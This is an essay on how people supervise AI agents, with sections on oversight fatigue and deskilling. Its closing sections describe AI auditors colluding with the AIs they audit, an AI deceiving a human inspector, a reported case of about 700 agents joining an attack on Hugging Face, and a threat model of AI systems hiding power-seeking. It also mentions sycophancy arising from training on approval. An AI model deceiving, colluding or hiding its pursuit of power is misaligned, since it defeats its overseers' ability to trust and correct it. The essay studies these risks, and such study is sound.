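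Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that programmers with fewer than 50 sessions on Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But they also interrupted it more often as they gained experience, going from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or is stopped by the user.

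Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This fits the numbers and is more reassuring than the idea that people stop paying attention. However, experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The figures also don't show how often users should have interrupted and didn't, so a user who stops an agent in 9% of turns might still be missing most of its mistakes.

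People most often interrupted the agent to correct it or give it technical information it lacked (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, they interrupted because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped by itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not have asked at the right moments.

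The right time for an agent to interrupt depends on the person as well as the task. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which people tolerated urgent interruptions from an agent but disliked non-urgent ones. The library agent should therefore contact the analyst immediately if it finds borrowers' addresses in a public file, but it can save a question about chart colours until she next opens the project.

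### Several agents in one workspace

The analyst could divide the work among several agents, but she would then have to keep track of how their findings fit together. In *Treadstone*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to make this easier with a shared feed modelled on social media. Five agents post findings, reply to each other and answer the user's questions. They specialise in statistics, charts, background research, summaries, and looking for patterns nobody has asked about.

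When the user posts a question, each agent rates from 0 to 10 how useful its answer would be. The agent with the highest rating replies first, and the others reconsider in light of that reply. A simple question about an average usually gets one answer, while a question about how something has changed over 30 years may get a summary, a chart and an interpretation. The system also labels posts as evidence, questions or hypotheses, and draws a map of which posts support or contradict each other.

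Lee and colleagues had 24 people explore one dataset with *Treadstone* and another with ChatGPT, spending half an hour on each. Of the participants, 75% thought *Treadstone* supported exploration better, but 62.5% found ChatGPT easier to use. Some welcomed ideas they hadn't asked for, but one said the amount of information was overwhelming when several agents spoke at once.

The study measured what people thought of the two systems, not whether their conclusions were right. It also compared five agents in a feed with one agent in a chat, so we can't tell how much the feed itself helped. Lee and colleagues point out that sessions lasting days would produce a much denser record than the one their participants followed.

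### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study how people control robots have a formula for this, called fan-out:

number of agents = (time an agent can be left alone ÷ time it needs from the person) + 1.

Suppose each agent can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs three minutes of an analyst's attention. While one agent works, she can attend to ten others for three minutes each and return just as the first needs her again. She can therefore supervise 30/3 + 1 = 11 agents.

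She could manage at most eleven agents, and only if she were busy every minute and no two agents needed her at once. If she also took two minutes to remember what each agent was doing, every visit would take five minutes and the maximum would fall to seven. It would fall further if she wanted to keep half her time for other work.

Longer reviews reduce it even more:

| An agent works alone for | It then needs | One person can supervise |
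|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3 minutes | 11 agents |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 4 agents |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 agents |
| 1 hour | 6 minutes | 11 agents |
| 2 hours | 1 hour | 3 agents |

The first and fourth rows show why one person can't necessarily supervise more agents when each works for longer. If every ten minutes of an agent's work takes one minute to check, the analyst can supervise 11 agents however long each one runs. That number rises only if checking takes a smaller share of the time, for example because a program does most of the checking. Faster agents can reduce the number. An agent that does twice as much in 30 minutes may need six minutes of checking instead of three, and the analyst could then supervise only six agents.

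According to Anthropic's data, Claude Code worked alone for less than about 45 seconds in half of its turns in early 2026. If a user needed 30 seconds to read each result and reply, she could supervise two agents whose turns lasted 45 seconds. One turn in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes. If she needed 15 minutes to review each turn of that length, she could supervise four agents.

But the formula requires the time that an agent can *safely* be left alone, which may be shorter than the time it runs before stopping. If the library agent starts to alter the live database after five minutes, the analyst needs to know then, even if the agent could run for another 40. Automatic checks and reversible actions can lengthen this safe time and so increase the number of agents a person can supervise.

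### Reviewing the result

On Thursday the agent delivers a 30-page report concluding that shorter opening hours explain most of the loss of borrowers. To review it, the analyst needs to be able to trace each important claim to the data and calculation behind it. The interface should also show her the agent's assumptions, the other explanations it tried, and what it left unchecked. If she gets only the report, she has to repeat much of the analysis or take it on trust.

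Work that passes automatic tests can still be unacceptable. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that pass a standard benchmark. A person therefore still has to review the agent's work, and programmers are the first profession to do this in large numbers. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

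*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined how reviewers change as they gain experience with agents' work. It covered 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written changes to public software projects. Between the earlier and later half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. As reviewers gained experience, the average number of comments on specific lines also fell by 22%, and the typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

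In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The agents' changes had not obviously become easier to review either, since they didn't get shorter. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that growing workloads and habit made reviewers less thorough.

They admit that they couldn't measure whether the agents' code had improved, which is a serious gap. Their main evidence is that people who approved more also commented less. But reviewers would do the same if the code were better, because they would find fewer problems to comment on. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to count the faults that reviewers let through. The longer waits are easier to interpret as a sign of strain, although they include time when nobody was looking at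 the code.

Other research suggests that much of the extra code doesn't turn into extra products. In a study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. A team with both increases would have more than twice as much coding activity per release as before. Slow review could be one cause. Programmers may also be using AI for experiments they never meant to release, or splitting their work into smaller pieces.

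People are also poor judges of how much time an agent saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so its result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. In early 2026 METR reported that newer data pointed towards a time saving, but it considered the estimate unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The gap between the programmers' estimates and their measured times is still a good reason to measure review time, and not just ask people about it.

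Reviewers can save time by choosing what to check. The analyst doesn't need to verify every chart in the library report. If the council is going to lengthen opening hours because of the report, she should spend most of her time on the finding that supports that decision. She could check whether borrowers left before or after the hours changed, and recalculate the figures for one or two branches herself. An interface could help by ranking the agent's assumptions by how much the finding would change if each one were wrong.

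### Undoing mistakes

Some mistakes will get through, so the analyst also needs a way to reverse them. The interface should list everything the agent changed, mark which changes she can undo, and let her restore an earlier version without losing the good work done since. Otherwise she may find out on Friday morning that the agent merged two branches' records on Tuesday, and have to start again from Monday's data.

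Mistakes in software are unusually easy to undo because programmers keep every saved version of their files. Auto mode therefore lets agents edit project files freely, but it checks what would be lost before allowing a command that would erase unsaved work. A library could get some of the same protection by giving the agent a copy of its records and applying the changes to the live system only after someone has approved them as a batch.

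In Anthropic's sample of almost a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent would take about eight irreversible actions in every 1,000. An email program can hold a message for ten minutes before sending it, which gives the user time to notice a mistake. For actions that can't be delayed or reversed, it makes sense to require the user's approval even if everything else runs automatically.

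Undoing the damage doesn't fix its cause. If the agent merged the two branches because they have similar names, it will probably do so again next year unless someone corrects its understanding. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the person and the agent share this work. In the study they rely on, users liked sharing the adapting most, letting the agent adapt by itself second, and doing all the adapting themselves least. For example, the library agent could explain why it thought the branches were the same, and the analyst could tell it how to distinguish them.

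The agent then has to remember the correction. The nine agents that Zhu and colleagues rated averaged −0.50 on remembering their users' goals and values, and did worse, at −1.22, on discouraging unhealthy dependence. But the evaluators spent only about an hour and a half on each agent, which is very little time to judge how an agent behaves over months.

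## What happens to the person's skill and role as machines improve

Working with an agent for months also changes the person. At first, the library analyst could redo any of the agent's calculations herself. If she never does, she may no longer be able to after a few years, although she will still have to step in when something goes wrong.

### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that engineers of industrial plants and cockpits automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, but automation takes away the practice that both jobs require.

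An experienced operator can adjust a process with a few well-timed changes, while a beginner overshoots, overcorrects, and makes the process swing back and forth. Bainbridge pointed out that an expert who has only watched the machine for years may have become a beginner again. She will also usually take over because something has broken, when the job demands more skill than normal.

Taking over also requires knowing what is happening at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm has to act without that preparation.

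Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't help, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, it has given what Bainbridge called "an impossible task" to the operator, who must check those decisions with worse judgement.

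The same thing can happen in an office. Suppose a tax adviser prepares 1,000 returns a year, and 30 of them are hard. If an agent takes over the other 970, every return she sees is hard, and she no longer does the ordinary ones that taught her what to expect.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on simulators. A simulator can't include faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to teach general strategies as well. She added that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they get the least practice.

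### Doctors who had AI and then worked without it

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking among other things for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

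The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. But the two groups of patients, and the seasons in which they were examined, may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't account for.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total. The researchers recorded how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm:

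| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had the software. Once the researchers accounted for differences between patients, neither group did detectably better or worse after AI than before it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A loss that reverses only after doctors stop using AI would still be a problem for most hospitals, which will keep the software and need their doctors' unaided skill when it fails. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it. They may have paid it little attention,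 which would make them unlikely to become dependent on it.

### Programmers who learn with AI

Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would never acquire. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI similarly keeps programmers from acquiring skills. In their trial at Anthropic, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, could consult an AI assistant that could write the full solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

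The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. Shen and Tamkin also give the difference as 4.15 of 27 points, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but either way it is unlikely to be chance (p = .01). The AI group didn't finish significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a person supervising a coding agent most needs. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them themselves, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

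The results depended heavily on how people used the assistant:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
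| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI. But they chose their own methods, so they may just have been more interested in learning. The trial also tested people right after they had worked with Trio for at most 35 minutes, so its results are weak evidence of what they would have learned over a year.

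There is stronger evidence that the design of the help matters. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. Access to an ordinary ChatGPT interface raised students' grades in practice sessions by 48%, but lowered their grades by 17% in a later exam taken without AI. An AI tutor that gave hints also raised practice grades, without lowering exam grades.

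### People who kept or gained skill

Some people do better after working with AI, even when they no longer have it. Yao describes a three-month experiment by David Autor and colleagues with patent lawyers, which covered 133 lawyers at 11 American firms, according to the newsletter The Signal. On a later task without AI, those who had used it scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, enough to move an average lawyer to about the 63rd percentile. But the gain came from the senior lawyers. Junior lawyers didn't improve on average, and more of them did either well or badly.

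A senior lawyer who reads an AI's draft can probably see why one of its clauses is better than hers and use the idea again. A junior lawyer may not know which parts to copy. This would be a problem for law firms, because their future senior lawyers have to come from the current juniors.

Beginners can gain too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with detection software later performed better on measures of quality, though the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. Yao reports that call-centre workers handled chats faster during outages of their AI assistant than they had before they got it. In a University of Minnesota study described in Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, AI helped law students with the early stages of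 a project, and they still benefited after the researchers took the AI away. Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) cautions that the tasks were more structured than much real legal work.

People seem most likely to learn from AI when they still do some of the thinking and already know enough to judge its output. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concedes that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Companies' usage records can't settle the question either, because they don't show what people could do without AI.

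### Whether supervising agents wears people out

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who approves an agent's steps gathers less evidence and weighs fewer alternatives than someone who does the work herself. Over time she gets worse at both, and the agent's interface gives her little help.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could make this worse. Suppose a tired analyst approves a short, confident summary faster than one that lists uncertainties. If the developer treats her approval as a sign of good work, training will favour confident summaries, even if nobody intends it, and the next version will give her even less reason to look closely. They present this cycle as a possibility, though a similar effect, sycophancy caused by training on people's approval, is well documented.

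They propose six kinds of remedy, which the library analyst and her employer might apply like this:

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | She writes down why she thinks borrowers left before she reads the agent's answer |
| Better-chosen decisions | She reviews related changes together, and a program checks the routine ones |
| Monitoring of oversight | A colleague plants an error in a report to see whether she catches it |
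| Training | She regularly analyses some records without AI |
| Limits on workload | She takes breaks and shares long reviews with a colleague |
| Better-designed roles | Her employer doesn't reward her for approving more reports |

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance, and that employers might use the results to judge performance. They recommend combining remedies, because planted errors and breaks still help when the overseer's own judgement has declined. Their list of remedies draws mainly on research into earlier automation, so how well it works with agents still needs testing.

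A serious objection to these remedies is the time they take. Batch reviews and automatic checks can save time, but most of the others add work, and a company that adopts them may lose business to one that doesn't. An analyst who keeps in practice by working without AI one day in ten loses at most a tenth of her output, which is a tolerable loss. Careful review becomes harder to justify as agents get faster. If an agent takes 30 minutes over a task and a person takes ten to review it, the review is a quarter of the total time. If the next agent needs only three minutes, the same review is 77% of the total, and people will be much more tempted to skip it.

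Skipping reviews saves money only if the mistakes they would have caught are cheap. When mistakes are expensive, a company that keeps its reviews may end up better off, though perhaps too late if the damage takes years to appear. Regulators can also impose the same cost on every company. Airlines have to give their pilots regular simulator training, so none can undercut the others by skipping it. A similar rule for agents would need to require tests of whether overseers catch errors, because a company could easily satisfy a rule that only required an overseer to be present.

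### What happened in chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that were overtaking them. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier.

In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov described a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Teams of people and chess programs beat even the strongest computers playing alone. The winners were two American amateurs with three ordinary computers, who defeated grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine mattered more than chess skill or computing power.

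It is less clear when such teams stopped beating engines. In a widely repeated count from a 2014 tournament, the teams won 53 games and the engines 42, but the count is hard to interpret without the number of games each side played. An engine playing alone reportedly won a similar event in 2017. Engines have become much stronger since then, and few experts now expect a person to improve on an engine's moves at normal playing speed.

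Even the early victories are hard to interpret, because the tournaments did not compare the same engines on the same computers with and without a person. The amateurs of 2005 may have gained mainly from comparing the suggestions of several machines, which a program could also do. Later results are hard to interpret because strong engines draw most of their games. A team slightly better than its opponent, winning one game in 50 on average and drawing the rest, would still have a 36% chance of playing 50 games without a win. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and take days over each move, so many top-level games are draws that we can learn little from the results about what the players add.

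Computers have stayed useful longer as teachers. Yao cites research by Gaessler and Piezunka in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. Most of the gain went to lower-rated players, while ratings at world-champion level stayed flat. Serious contests ban computers, so players who trained with them still had to think for themselves.

### What a person can still contribute

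A chess player's goal is to win, and the engine is built to pursue that goal. In most other work, a person knows things about her situation and wishes that the agent lacks. This advantage will shrink as agents gain access to more emails, sensors and records of past decisions. Working with AI can also make her lose some of this knowledge. According to Yao, Fügener and colleagues found in 2021 that AI advice made people's answers converge, and that people lost some of the knowledge that the AI lacked. Her knowledge of her own wishes should remain an advantage the longest, especially when she has yet to form those wishes. But she may be able to supply it by answering a few questions, without checking any of the work.

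Authority to set goals doesn't depend on being better at the task. A couple can tell an architect that they want a smaller kitchen even if they could never design one. A person can keep setting the goals for as long as the law and the agent's design let her decide. But her authority becomes a formality if she doesn't understand the choices well enough to have a view. An agent that picks the options and describes them persuasively could steer her to a particular answer without disobeying her.

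As AI improves, the benefit of combining its estimates with a person's independent ones is likely to fade first. In the earlier example, combining them helped because the typical errors were similar in size, ten days for the AI and 15 for the builder. If the AI improves until it is typically off by only one day, the builder's estimate should get less than half of one per cent of the weight, and including it will reduce the AI's error by about 0.2%, even if their errors are unrelated. An AI from a different developer might add more if it makes different mistakes. A person who catches rare but very harmful errors will remain valuable for longer.

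Accountability could last much longer, because it depends on what society demands rather than on who is more skilled. Bainbridge expected people to stay involved in automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk ones without a human component. Patients may want a doctor who can lose her licence, however good the software is. But holding someone responsible protects people only if that person can affect the result. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system she barely controlled. The law could instead hold the company that built or deployed the system liable, which would keep someone accountable without requiring anyone to review each decision.

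### Partnership with far more capable systems

Licklider expected machines to outgrow the partnership eventually, and people who have thought about much more capable AI disagree about what could replace it.

One hope is that people could stay in charge without following the details, like the owner of a company with a superb manager. *What Success Might Look Like* imagines Alice, who runs a company whose AI does research she can't understand. Her assistant Bob, a copy of that AI, spends the night working out how to explain the research, then takes her through explanatory models that change as she asks questions. After a few hours they settle on the key decisions she has to make.

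The best argument for this picture is that people already control many things they don't understand, by judging the results. A passenger who knows nothing about jet engines can tell that her plane has landed in the wrong city. Similarly, Alice needs to know how the research will affect people, not how it works. Other companies' AIs check Bob's plans and explanations, and an international institution run by people can change the AIs' goals if those goals turn out to be wrong.

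But the story assumes that someone has solved the technical problem of making AI follow people's wishes. Even in the story, a human inspector would not catch an AI that intended to deceive him. The owner of a real company can hire auditors who understand the accounts as well as the manager does, but Alice's auditors would have to be AIs, which might collude with the AIs they audit. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, although systems from different developers might be less likely to cooperate. The arrangement also depends on people like Alice continuing to make an effort when the AIs would manage well without them for years. The international institution would have to police companies that, to move faster, stopped trying to understand their AIs.

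Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, would prefer that people and AI grow together in many small communities. Each community would have an AI steward that served only that community and helped its members work out together what they wanted. Tang compares the result to a cell, whose mitochondria were once separate organisms. Several communities could settle larger questions among themselves.

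With this approach, nobody has to write down the values of all humanity. A village can decide what it owes its own members much more easily than a philosopher can settle what all people owe each other. People would also begin with systems they can already understand, such as the algorithms that choose what social-media users see, and move on only once they could control those. Tang points out that when governments agreed to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, the alternatives were not yet commercially viable at scale, so people can restrict a profitable technology if they act together.

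The AI safety researcher plex doubts that these communities would survive. A more capable agent sees further ahead and can steer towards situations that give it even more influence. Systems that spend resources on looking after people will tend to lose to systems that don't. If a system spent 2% of its resources on this care in each round of investment, a rival that started out equal but skipped it would be twice as large after about 35 rounds. That would take 35 years if a round lasted a year, but less than three if it lasted a month. Companies would hand over one decision after another to keep up, without anyone needing to plan it.

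A rule that protected people could remove the rival's advantage. In the example, a fine of 20% of the rival's resources would be enough if inspectors caught it in more than one round in ten. But plex expects a system's pursuit of power to be much easier to hide than to detect, and expects companies to comply as cheaply as they can. A system that had to support 100,000 people, for instance, might give them the least that the rule allowed. Plex also considers the ozone agreement less encouraging than it looks, because the chemicals were worth far less than AI and companies had reasonably good substitutes.

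Tang and plex agree that someone has to be able to stop systems that break the rules, and that better cooperation among people would help. In plex's view, cooperation would mainly give people more time to work out how to keep an AI's goals stable while it improves itself. Tang hopes it would also enable people to stop if they found that they couldn't safely go further.
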